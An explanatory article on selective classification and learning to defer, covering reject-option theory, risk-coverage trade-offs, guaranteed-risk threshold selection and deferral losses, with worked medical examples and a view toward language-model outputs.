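# Selective classification and learning to defer for language-model outputs

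## What do abstaining and deferring mean for a model that writes text?

Selective classification, also called the reject option, is the study of machine-learning models that may withhold an answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea back to 1970. In learning to defer, a newer idea, the model hands the question to a person or another model, whose answer is then used. Researchers developed both ideas for classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. Language models like those behind today's chatbots instead write their answers piece by piece, and it is not obvious how much of the older theory applies to them.

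A patient describes a sore throat, a fever and swollen glands to a language model that answers medical questions, and asks what the illness is. The model can name a disease, abstain by giving no answer or saying "I don't know", or defer by passing the question to a doctor. Naming the wrong disease may do harm, and abstaining leaves the patient without an answer. Deferring costs money, and the doctor can also be wrong.

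Language models rarely abstain, even when given the option. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice medical questions and added an option that read "I abstain". Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) also found that highly accurate models often fail to abstain when uncertain, and that neither larger models nor more elaborate prompts helped much. These failures explain the interest in a separate rule that decides whether the model's answer reaches the user.

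### Ten questions and two thresholds

A classifier is a function f that gives each input x one label from a finite list. Its confidence score is a single number attached to that label, usually the probability the model assigns to it. The rejector is the rule that determines whether the answer is released. In its simplest form, it compares the score with a threshold. Here are ten fictitious medical questions, sorted by score, with the model's results and a doctor's results on the same questions.

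| Question | Confidence score | Model | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | right |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | wrong |
| 3 | 0.91 | right | right |
| 4 | 0.87 | right | right |
| 5 | 0.82 | wrong | right |
| 6 | 0.76 | right | wrong |
| 7 | 0.69 | right | right |
| 8 | 0.58 | wrong | right |
| 9 | 0.44 | right | wrong |
| 10 | 0.31 | wrong | right |

If the model answers all ten questions, it gets three wrong, so its base risk, μ, is 30%. With a threshold of 0.60, it answers questions 1 to 7 and abstains on the rest, so its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, is 70%. One of those seven answers is wrong, so its selective risk, the average loss on the answered inputs, is 1/7, or about 14%. With a threshold of 0.85, it answers only four questions, all correctly, which lowers coverage to 40% and selective risk to zero.

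The stricter threshold also suppresses right answers to questions 6, 7 and 9. The risk does not fall steadily as the threshold rises. At 0.80 the model answers five questions and gets one wrong, a selective risk of 20%. This is higher than the risk at 0.60, even though the model answers fewer questions, because its wrong answer to question 5 has a high score.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the rejector as a function g(x) that equals 1 when the model answers and 0 when it abstains. With ℓ for the loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one) and E for the average over all inputs, coverage and selective risk are

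φ = E[g(x)]  and  R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ.

Only the order of the scores matters here. If every score in the table and the threshold were halved, the model would answer the same questions. So a score can be useless as a probability and still be useful for deciding which questions to answer, provided that wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones.

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) had Alibaba's language model Qwen 3.8 27B either diagnose or abstain on 200 partial records of 50 synthetic patients. The model itself was the rejector. It gave 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and abstained 63 times, for a coverage of 68.5% and a selective risk of 32/137, about 23%. The base risk is unknown because the model named no disease in the 63 cases where it abstained.

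Hendrickx and colleagues separate two reasons for abstaining. An input may be ambiguous, as when two diseases produce the same symptoms and no amount of extra training data would distinguish them. It may also be novel, meaning too different from the training data. A score based on the model's own output works well for detecting ambiguity. It is less reliable for detecting novelty because many models give wrong predictions with high scores on unfamiliar inputs, so some systems compare the input with the training data before the model makes a prediction.

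### Deferring, asking and refusing

A model that abstains leaves the question unanswered, while a model that defers passes it to an expert, the field's word for whoever receives the case, regardless of skill. The doctor in the table makes three errors in ten, as many as the model, but on different questions. With the threshold at 0.60, the doctor receives questions 8, 9 and 10 and gets one wrong, and the model gets question 5 wrong, so the pair makes two errors in ten. At 0.85, the doctor receives six questions and gets two wrong, while the model makes no mistakes. The pair still makes two errors in ten, but the doctor answers twice as many questions. The ideal split would send questions 5, 8 and 10 to the doctor and produce no errors, but no threshold on the model's score can achieve it.

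Deferral needs its own theory because the right decision depends on the expert as well as the model. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Plain rejection would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. The expert may also have information that the model lacks. For example, a doctor can examine the patient's throat. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) allows for this in its set-up, where a rejector chooses between the classifier and the expert.

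The expert can be another model instead of a human. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) train models to choose, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a stronger system. In a cascade, by contrast, the cheap model runs first, and the rejector uses its output to decide whether to call the expensive one.

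A model can also ask for more information, but studies that offer only "answer" or "abstain" cannot measure this. Yang and Wu gave Qwen the same 200 records but replaced abstaining with two choices, asking for one more item from the record or deferring to a clinician. Coverage fell to 54%, and by their figures the selective risk rose to about 28%, so the model diagnosed fewer patients and was no more reliable on those it did diagnose. With only 50 synthetic patients, the rise may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a model given more alternatives to answering will use them well. The meaning of "defer" also varies between studies. In *DoC* (2026), a system that follows a conversation between clinician and patient, it means waiting for more evidence, with no expert involved.

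Refusing on policy grounds differs from abstaining for lack of confidence. For example, a model may decline to tell a patient the lethal dose of a common painkiller, though it may well have the correct figure. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) count such refusals as abstention, along with not answering because a question is unanswerable or because confidence is low. This broad definition suits studies of how chatbots behave, but not studies of error rates, because a refusal depends on what the user wants, while a confidence score depends on whether the answer is right. Mixing the two makes coverage drop for reasons unrelated to mistakes.

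### A price or a limit

One way to choose the threshold is to assign a penalty to abstaining. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and an abstention 0.25, the total in the table is 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75 for the threshold of 0.60 and 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 for the threshold of 0.85, so the stricter threshold is better. If the penalty for abstaining rises to 0.40, the totals become 2.2 and 2.4, and the looser threshold is better. The best policy for a given abstention penalty, known as Chow's rule, is to answer whenever the expected penalty for answering is below the penalty for abstaining.

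The penalty for abstaining can be hard to set, and Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to the driver. Their alternative is to fix a target risk α, the highest selective risk that the user will accept, and answer as many inputs as that allows. With α at 15%, the best choice in the table is the threshold of 0.60, which gives 70% coverage. With α at 10%, it is 0.85, and coverage drops to 40%. One can instead limit how often the model may abstain and minimize the selective risk. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends this for bottlenecks like that of a clinic whose doctors can see only so many cases a day.

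Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that these formulations, whether they set a penalty for abstaining, a limit on risk or a limit on coverage, all lead to the same kind of rule and differ only in the threshold. The model answers if the expected loss of answering the given input is below the threshold and abstains if it is above. If the two are equal, in some cases the model chooses at random, with a set probability. The proof assumes that the true distribution of inputs and labels is known. In practice it is unknown, so the confidence score has to stand in for the expected loss.

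### From ten questions to a guarantee

A model that is wrong half the time still has a one in sixteen chance of answering four questions out of four correctly. Choosing a threshold reliably therefore requires a calibration set, a larger collection of labelled examples not used to train the model. Even this set can, by chance, make the model look better than it is, so a guarantee about risk usually includes a failure probability δ as well as a target. Geifman and El-Yaniv require that, over random draws of the calibration set, the selective risk exceeds its target with probability less than δ.

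These guarantees require some link between the calibration set and later inputs. The usual assumption is that all the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none affects another. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption, which requires only that every ordering of the examples be equally probable. Patient records drawn at random without replacement from a set of a thousand are exchangeable but not independent, because no record can be drawn twice. Records in date order are neither exchangeable nor independent if illnesses vary by season, with hay fever in summer and influenza in winter.

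Conformal methods set a threshold from scores on a calibration set and, given exchangeability, provide a guarantee that holds even if the model's probabilities are badly off. Machcha and colleagues apply one to medical exam questions. They use 30% of the questions for calibration and score each by one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. They set the threshold so that about 90% of these scores are at or below it. For a new question, they keep every option whose score is within the threshold, and this set contains the right option with a probability of at least 90%. The set indicates that the model is confident if it has only one option and unsure if it has more.

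The conformal literature also calls that 90% "coverage", meaning the share of sets that contain the right option, not the share of questions answered. This guarantee does not limit selective risk. If a fifth of the questions get a set with a single option, half of those single answers could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It takes the prompt and the part of the answer written so far, the prefix, and computes for every token in the vocabulary the probability that it comes next. One token joins the prefix and the computation starts again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. This token-by-token dependence on the model's own earlier output is what "autoregressive" means. The probability of a whole answer y₁, …, yₙ to a prompt x follows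 from the chain rule:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

For the patient with the sore throat, if each word is one token, the model might give "Viral" a probability of 0.5 as the first word, "Glandular" 0.4 and "Infectious" 0.1. After "Viral", it might give "pharyngitis" 0.5 and several other words less. It might give "fever" 0.95 after "Glandular" and "mononucleosis" 0.95 after "Infectious". By the chain rule, "Viral pharyngitis" would have a probability of 0.25, "Glandular fever" 0.38 and "Infectious mononucleosis" 0.095.

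Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Here it writes "Viral pharyngitis", although "Glandular fever" is more probable as a whole. An exhaustive search for the best sequence is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats greedy decoding as an approximation to that search. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, often after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened the distribution. The same question can then get a different answer when it is asked again. The definitions above fit sampling less well, because question 5 in the table then has a probability of being answered correctly instead of a fixed mark.

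These complications don't show up in multiple-choice exams. Machcha and colleagues have the model answer with a single token that names an option, and the token's probability works as a confidence score, as it would for a classifier. Generating free text differs from classification in three ways.

A classifier produces one distribution over labels, but a language model, as Gupta and colleagues point out, produces a distribution for each token, and the number of tokens varies from answer to answer. "Viral pharyngitis" comes with two probabilities, and a long explanation comes with hundreds, which must be reduced to one number before a threshold can be applied.

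A correct answer can also be worded in many ways. Glandular fever and infectious mononucleosis are the same disease, and the model above gives that disease a probability of at least 0.38 + 0.095 = 0.475, but no single sequence has that probability. Marking is harder too, because comparing an answer with one stored phrase would reject correct answers that are worded differently.

Each token also depends on the ones before it. Once greedy decoding has produced "Viral", the answer can no longer be "glandular fever". For the same reason, the tokens of an answer are not i.i.d. examples. A hundred independent answers of fifty tokens each provide a hundred independent observations, not five thousand.

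## How can a classifier be held to a chosen error rate by letting it abstain?

The oldest answer is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on character-recognition systems in the 1950s. Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a right one costs nothing and abstaining costs c. For an input x, let p(x) be the probability of its most likely label. The expected cost of choosing that label is 1 − p(x), the probability that it is wrong. This has to be below c, so the rule becomes:

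answer if p(x) > 1 − c, and abstain if p(x) < 1 − c.

With c = 0.2 and two possible labels, "ill" and "healthy", the classifier answers "ill" if the probability of illness is above 0.8, answers "healthy" if it is below 0.2, and otherwise abstains. It doesn't need the exact probability, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). At c = 0.5 the abstention range disappears, because the more likely label always has a probability of at least 0.5.

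The abstention penalty c also caps the selective risk, because every answered input has an error probability below c. A user who wants at most 5% errors could set c = 0.05, but this is stricter than necessary, because most answered inputs have an error probability well below 0.05. Franc and colleagues prove that the best error-probability cut-off for a target risk is never below the target and can be above it.

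In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated from the abstentions alone. If c rises from 0.20 to 0.21, the classifier starts answering the inputs whose error probability lies between those values. If these are 2% of all inputs, they add about 0.02 × 0.205, or 0.4 percentage points, to the share of all inputs that it gets wrong. Adding up these increases from c = 0 up to its current value gives the error rate without any labelled examples.

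All this requires the true class probabilities. A classifier that assigns 0.9 to labels that are right only 70% of the time will answer at c = 0.2, although the expected cost of answering is 0.3. If it exaggerated every probability in the same way, a higher threshold would fix the problem. But it may be overconfident about influenza and underconfident about tonsillitis, in which case no single threshold works for both. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) note in their review of earlier work in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain such errors.

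### The risk-coverage curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a selective classifier by its coverage and its selective risk, neither of which involves a penalty. Plotting the two as the threshold is lowered gives the risk-coverage curve. For the ten medical questions in the earlier table, the risk is zero up to 40% coverage, then 20% at 50% coverage, 17% at 60%, 14% at 70%, 25% at 80%, 22% at 90% and 30% at 100%.

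If the score ranked inputs by their true error probability, the true error rate would never fall as coverage grew, because each added input would be at least as error-prone as those before it. The dips in this curve could come from the score misranking some questions, from the sample of only ten, or both.

You can choose a point on this curve by setting a penalty for abstaining, a risk limit or a coverage limit. With a penalty c for each abstention, the average loss is c(1 − φ) + Rφ, where φ is coverage and R is selective risk, so users with different penalties can find their own best points on the same curve.

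Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which Franc and colleagues interpret as the expected selective risk when someone picks the coverage at random. In the ten-question example, the area is about 13%. This measure is useful for comparing scores, but it doesn't show whether a classifier can meet a particular target.

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied which combinations of risk and coverage a learning algorithm can reach with probability at least 1 − δ in the noise-free case, where some function from a known class labels every input correctly. To achieve zero risk, their classifier answers only where all the functions that fit the training data agree. The true function is one of them, so the answers are never wrong. If the class is finite, the guaranteed upper bound on the abstention rate shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. For infinite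 classes, even those that separate labels with a straight line, some distributions make the classifier abstain on everything.

Medical data are noisy, since two patients with the same symptoms can have different illnesses. Limiting the errors of an ordinary trained classifier requires another method.

### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv take the classifier and its score as given and look only for a threshold. Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), requires a calibration set of m labelled examples, a target risk α and a failure probability δ. It works as follows:

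1. Sort the calibration examples by score.
2. Use the score of the middle example as a trial threshold.
3. Count the examples at or above the threshold, n, and the errors among them, e.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk from n and e.
5. If the bound is below α, try a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise, try a higher one.
6. After log₂ m rounds, rounded up, return the last threshold and its bound.

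With 1,000 examples, the search takes ten rounds. The guarantee applies to the bound the search returns, so the user can tell that the search missed its target if that bound is above α.

The bound in step 4 comes from the binomial distribution. If the true error rate is b, the probability of making at most e errors on n independent cases is

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, e,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The bound is the value of b that makes this sum equal to δ. Any higher error rate would produce so few errors with a probability below δ.

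If there are no errors, the sum is (1 − b)ⁿ. To certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, n must satisfy 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires at least 59 cases. With one error, the requirement rises to 93. These numbers count only accepted cases, those at or above the threshold. A classifier that accepts 60% of its inputs would need about 100 labelled examples to get 59 accepted ones.

This calculation holds for one threshold fixed in advance. SGR tests several, and any test can go wrong by chance. The probability that at least one goes wrong is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of rounds. With ten rounds, each test is allowed a 0.005 probability of going wrong, and certifying a 5% error rate takes 104 accepted cases with no errors. Dividing δ among all 1,000 possible thresholds would raise this to 194.

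Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their network had a base error rate of about 6.5%, and they used its largest output probability as the score. They used about 5,000 images each for calibration and testing, with δ = 0.001. For a target of 1%, the test risk was 0.92% at 78.6% coverage. On ImageNet, which has more images and many more categories, they counted a prediction as right if the correct label was among the network's top five. For a target of 2%, the test risk was 1.89% at 59% coverage. Both networks are long out of date, so the coverage figures are now of historical interest. The algorithm is still in use; *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), for instance, applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

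Geifman and El-Yaniv's published figures don't support the 99.9% confidence they claim. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the calibration half contained about 3,911 accepted images with 31 errors. A classifier with a true error rate of exactly 1% would make 31 or fewer errors about one time in nine, far more often than δ = 0.001 allows. Solving their equation with δ divided by the 13 rounds gives a bound of about 1.5%, but their table shows 0.99%. The ImageNet bound should likewise be about 2.3% instead of 2%. The problem is in the reported bounds and doesn't affect the test results or the binomial formula.

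### A poor score costs coverage

The bound depends only on n and e. The score determines which cases are accepted, but the binomial calculation is correct whether that selection is good or bad, so Geifman and El-Yaniv assume nothing about the score's quality.

If the score is a random number, the accepted inputs are a random sample of all inputs, so the selective risk equals the base risk at every threshold. The CIFAR-10 network has a base risk of 6.5%, so with a random score no threshold meets a 1% target and the classifier should abstain on everything. With the network's own output probabilities as the score, it could answer 78.6% of the same images. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, likewise finds that full abstention is the only valid rule for a language model with an uninformative score. He also derives a minimum abstention rate that applies however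 good the score is.

A procedure can therefore be valid without its score being useful. The procedure is valid if the selective risk stays within its limit with probability at least 1 − δ, and the score is useful if it allows this at high coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same ImageNet network. One was the largest output probability. The other measured how much the output varied when they ran the network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off. At 60% coverage, the network's top label was wrong 10% of the time with the first score and more than 20% of the time with the second. Either score could give a valid threshold, but the second would reach the same risk only at much lower coverage.

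With a poor score, the risk may also go up and down as the threshold falls. SGR may then move to stricter thresholds after one failed test and never try a looser one that would have passed. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that the final bound can be far from the target when the score is badly skewed.

The score must still be fixed before anyone uses the calibration labels. Kotte combines several scores into one by logistic regression, which he fits on separate data. Fitting the regression on the calibration set could favour a score that happens to suit those examples, and their error count would then be too low.

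The guarantee also applies to the average error rate over all the questions the classifier answers. If four fifths of the answered questions are about sore throats, with a 1% error rate, and one fifth are about rashes, with a 20% error rate, the selective risk is 4.8%. This meets a 5% limit even though one in five answers about rashes is wrong.

### Choosing and testing on the same sample

SGR takes each trial threshold from the score of a calibration example and tests it on the same calibration set. The results of earlier tests also determine which example supplies the next threshold. In their proof, Geifman and El-Yaniv apply the binomial bound as if each threshold had been fixed beforehand.

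The problem with using an example's own score is easy to correct. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), a paper on systems that check a model's chain of reasoning, gives the proof. ItVerifies the case where we choose a rank in advance, say the 60th highest score. If scores are continuous, so that there are no ties, then given the value of that score, the 59 cases above it are an i.i.d. sample from all possible cases above that value. The number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution, so the earlier calculation for 59 cases applies.

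SGR also counts the 60th case, which differs from the others because it lies exactly on the threshold. Counting it is harmless if cases on the threshold are at least as likely to be wrong as those above it. A sensible score has this property, but Geifman and El-Yaniv intended to assume nothing about the score. Leaving the 60th case out of the count removes the need for this assumption and makes the sample smaller by only one example.

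The dependence on earlier results is more serious. Ten rounds involve ten tests, but the search could end at almost any of 1,000 thresholds, depending on the results. *CascadeFilter* (2026) notes that bounds valid for each candidate separately are not enough when the calibration results determine which candidate is chosen. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the formula for independent tests. If N unsafe thresholds each have probability δ of passing, at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ. For twenty thresholds and δ = 5%, this is 64%. Tests on the same calibration set overlap, so the real figure is usually lower, but it is hard to calculate.

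SGR's division by ten can be defended if the candidate thresholds are fixed and the true risk rises steadily as the threshold falls. If a safe threshold fails its test by bad luck, the search moves to stricter thresholds, which are all safe, so only an unsafe threshold that passes can cause harm. Until a test gives a wrong result, the search follows the same path of at most ten tests whatever the sample, so dividing by ten is enough. This defence fails if the score ranks errors badly.

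### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) avoid these difficulties by listing the thresholds before they look at the calibration set. For each threshold they calculate a p-value, the probability that a classifier with a selective risk of exactly α would make no more errors than they observed. It is the same binomial sum as before, with α in place of b. A small p-value is evidence that the true risk is below α.

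Here is a fictitious calibration set of 500 questions, with a target risk of 10% and δ = 5%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed risk | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 0.014 |
| 0.90 | 120 | 6 | 5.0% | 0.038 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 15 | 7.5% | 0.143 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 18 | 6.0% | 0.010 |

The observed risk is below 10% in every row, but at 0.85 the margin is small enough to be luck.

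In fixed-sequence testing, the user sets the order of the thresholds in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, and compares each p-value with the full δ. Testing stops at the first failure. In the table, 0.95 and 0.90 pass and 0.85 fails, so 0.90 is the loosest certified threshold, with 24% coverage.

Repeated tests can all use the full 5% because the procedure cannot certify any unsafe threshold without first passing the first one in the list whose true risk is above α. The probability of passing that threshold is at most δ, regardless of how many thresholds follow it or the shape of the risk curve. With a 5% target, 59 accepted cases without an error are enough for each test, even with a thousand thresholds in the list. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) traces the method to statistical work of the 1990s.

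The alternative, the Bonferroni correction, is to test every threshold at δ divided by the number of thresholds. With four thresholds the limit is 0.0125, and only the threshold of 0.80 passes, giving 60% coverage. Here the correction does better than fixed-sequence testing, which stopped at 0.85 before reaching 0.80. But with a grid of 200 thresholds the limit would be 0.00025, and no row of the table would pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues found fixed-sequence testing much more powerful in their experiments, where the grids were fine and neighbouring thresholds accepted nearly the same cases.

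A compromise is to start at several points in the list and divide δ among them. Suppose the user starts at 0.95 and 0.80, with 2.5% for each. The first start certifies 0.95 and stops at 0.90, and the second certifies 0.80. The user must choose the starting points without looking at the results. *I-CALM* (2026) uses this version to decide which questions a language model should answer.

The order in which thresholds are tested affects coverage but not validity. A scan that starts with a very strict threshold may fail immediately for lack of data. With a target of 10% and δ = 5%, for example, a threshold needs at least 29 accepted cases to pass, even if all of them are correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore dropped thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images when they applied their method to ImageNet, with a target of 15% and δ = 10%. Kotte scans 200 thresholds for language-model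 outputs in descending order and requires at least 20 accepted cases. If no threshold passes, the classifier abstains on everything.

Some choices have no natural order, such as which of several scores to use. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, tests five scoring methods with 21 thresholds each and three sizes of calibration set, and divides δ among all 315 combinations. All the bounds then hold at once with 95% confidence, so the user can compare the results and pick the combination that accepts the most images. With this correction, certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes 171 accepted cases with no errors, about three times the 59 needed for a single threshold.

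## When should a decision go to an expert, and how is that rule learned?

A model that abstains pays the same penalty whichever question it leaves unanswered, but the result of deferring depends on who takes the case. Madras and colleagues therefore treat the model and the expert as one system and count the loss on whichever answer the system uses. Write f(x) for the model's label and m for the expert's, and let r(x) be 1 when the rejector sends the case to the expert and 0 when the model answers. For right-or-wrong answers, Mozannar and Sontag define the deferral loss as

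L(f, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · 1{f(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y}],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Selective risk involved dividing by coverage. Here there is no such division, because every input gets an answer and every wrong answer counts.

The best rule comes from looking at one input at a time. Let p(x) be the probability that the model's label is right for input x, and a(x) the probability that the expert is right. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − p(x) and deferring has an expected loss of 1 − a(x), so the rule is:

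defer if a(x) > p(x), and answer if a(x) < p(x).

If a(x) = p(x), either choice will do. Consulting the expert may also carry a penalty c, measured in errors. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the best rule then defers only if a(x) − p(x) > c.

Both probabilities depend on the information available to the rejector. If two patients have identical written descriptions, a doctor who examines their throats may still be right about one and wrong about the other, and no rule based on the descriptions can separate the two.

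Chow's rule is the special case in which the expert is always right, so a(x) is 1 and the system defers when p(x) < 1 − c. If the expert is right 90% of the time on every kind of input, the cut-off drops to 0.9 − c. Madras and colleagues prove more generally that when the expert's loss is constant, deferral is equivalent to abstention at a fixed penalty.

### Two questions that no threshold sorts correctly

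Suppose a system gets only two kinds of question, A and B, equally often. On A, the model is right with probability 0.6 and the expert with probability 0.5. On B, the model is right with probability 0.8 and the expert with probability 0.95.

| Rule | Question A | Question B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers both | 0.6 | 0.8 | 70% |
| Expert answers both | 0.5 | 0.95 | 72.5% |
| Defer if confidence is below 0.7 | 0.5 (expert) | 0.8 (model) | 65% |
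| Best rule | 0.6 (model) | 0.95 (expert) | 77.5% |

Deferring when the model's confidence is below 0.7 is worse than using either party alone, because it gives each question to the party that is worse at it. With a threshold below 0.6 the model answers everything, and with one above 0.8 the expert does, so no threshold gets past 72.5% accuracy. If a consultation counts as more than 0.15 of an error, the expert's advantage on B is too small to justify it, and the model should answer both questions.

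Even the best rule is wrong 22.5% of the time. A selective classifier could meet a stricter target by abstaining more, but a deferring system can't meet one just by deferring more, because the expert's mistakes also count.

For a confidence threshold to be good enough, Jitkrittum and colleagues require that ranking inputs by p(x) give the same order as ranking them by p(x) − a(x). In the table the two orders are opposite. An expert satisfies the condition if its accuracy is the same everywhere, or if it falls on hard inputs by less than the model's does. For example, if the expert were right with probability 0.85 on A and 0.95 on B, A should be deferred first, and A is also the question with the lower confidence. A large general model backing up a small one will often satisfy the condition in this way.

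They tested the condition with image classifiers, a small one that could defer to a larger one. When both had trained on all of ImageNet, a rule that also used the larger model's confidence did little better than a plain threshold on the smaller model's confidence. They then made the larger model a dog specialist by keeping only 4% or 2% of its non-dog training images. The plain threshold still sent it images of other things and did clearly worse. Thresholds also did badly when some classes had random labels, because they deferred images that both models could only guess at. Thresholds failed again when some classes were rare in the training data but the test data had equal numbers of each.

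In these settings, Jitkrittum and colleagues did better with a small network that predicts, from the first model's probabilities alone, how much a deferral would help. This works only if the second model's errors are predictable. When they trained the specialist on 8% of the other pictures, its errors became harder to predict, and a rejector with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units overfitted its training data.

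### A loss that training can minimise

The deferral loss is hard to minimise directly because it changes only when a predicted label or a deferral decision flips. A small adjustment to a network's weights usually doesn't change the loss, so gradient descent, the standard training method, has no slope to follow. Researchers minimise a smoother surrogate loss instead.

Mozannar and Sontag build theirs by treating deferral as one more label. For K labels the network produces K + 1 scores, and the softmax function turns these into positive shares q₁, …, q_K and q_defer that add up to 1. The system takes the option with the largest share. For an example with the right label y and the expert's answer m, the surrogate loss is

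−log q_y − 1{m = y} · log q_defer.

The first term is the cross-entropy loss that ordinary classifiers use, which falls as the right label's share rises. The second term is present only if the expert got this example right, and it falls as the share for deferring rises. So on examples that the expert gets wrong, training pushes only towards the right label. When the expert is right, training pushes both shares up, but they come out of the same total, so the loss is lowest when each is one half. Averaged over many similar inputs, the best share for deferring is larger the more often the expert is right.

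To see why the loss is consistent, average it over everything that can happen at one input x. Each label's −log q then has a weight equal to that label's probability, and −log q_defer has the weight a(x). A weighted sum of this kind is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights. The label probabilities add up to 1, so all the weights together come to 1 + a(x), and the best shares are

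q_y = P(y | x) / (1 + a(x))  and  q_defer = a(x) / (1 + a(x)).

Every share has the same divisor, so q_defer is largest exactly when a(x) exceeds the probability of the most likely label, which is also when the best rule defers. On question A, the top label's share is 0.6/1.5 = 0.40 and deferral's is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, so the model answers. On question B, the shares are 0.8/1.95 = 0.41 and 0.95/1.95 = 0.49, so the system defers.

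The shares are less useful as probabilities. Solving for the expert's accuracy gives q_defer / (1 − q_defer), so if an imperfectly trained network produces q_defer = 0.6, the estimate is 1.5, but a probability can't exceed 1. Verma and Nalisnick point out this defect in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) and propose another consistent loss, which trains a separate yes-or-no score for each label and one more for whether the expert is right.

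A plausible loss can easily be inconsistent. Mozannar and Sontag extended the loss used by Madras and colleagues to many labels and proved that the extended loss is inconsistent. In their CIFAR-10 test, the model trained with it learned never to defer, because the classifier's training loss went to zero while the expert's did not change.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a natural surrogate loss leads to the wrong expert. The system chooses an expert and whether to get extra information for that expert. The first expert has a cost of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while the second has a cost of 0.20 either way, so the best choice is the first expert without the information. The surrogate multiplies a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of information. With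 exponential losses, this amounts to choosing the expert with the lowest 2√(uv), where u and v are the expert's costs without and with the information. This value is 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so training picks the second, because the first expert's value is raised by the 0.90 cost of an option the system should never choose.

### Training the model and the rejector together or apart

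With unlimited data and an unrestricted class of functions, training a classifier to account for the expert gains nothing, because the best label for each input is the same either way. Mozannar and Sontag give a two-group example in which a more limited classifier does gain. The classifier can only separate labels with a straight line, which works well for the smaller group of inputs but not for the larger one, which the expert classifies perfectly. If the classifier is trained on all the inputs without regard to the expert, it will place its line to reduce the average error and probably fit neither group. It would be better to train it to fit only the smaller group and have the rejector send the larger one to the expert. A rejector added later can still send the larger group to the expert, but the line will remain badly placed for the smaller group.

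In simulations of 200 random problems of this type with ten-dimensional inputs, joint training beat a separately trained classifier and expert model by an average of 6.39 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 9.06). But this gain came from a modified loss that drops the first term whenever the expert is right. The original, consistent loss did no better than separate training.

Under the modified loss, the same averaging as before makes each label's weight the probability that the label is right and the expert is wrong. On question A, this probability is at most 0.5, which is also the weight for deferring. The modified loss therefore never favours answering question A, even though the model is more accurate than the expert.

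The original loss did help when data were scarce. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and a simulated expert who was perfect on five of the ten categories, the whole system reached 70.1% accuracy with this loss, compared with 62.3% with separate training. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the gain partly to training one network instead of two.

For language models joint training is rarely an option. Retraining a large model for each new expert is expensive, and someone who reaches it through a company's interface can't retrain it at all. The rejector then has to be fitted to a finished model, which researchers call post-hoc deferral. (Deferring a written answer raises further problems, which come later.)

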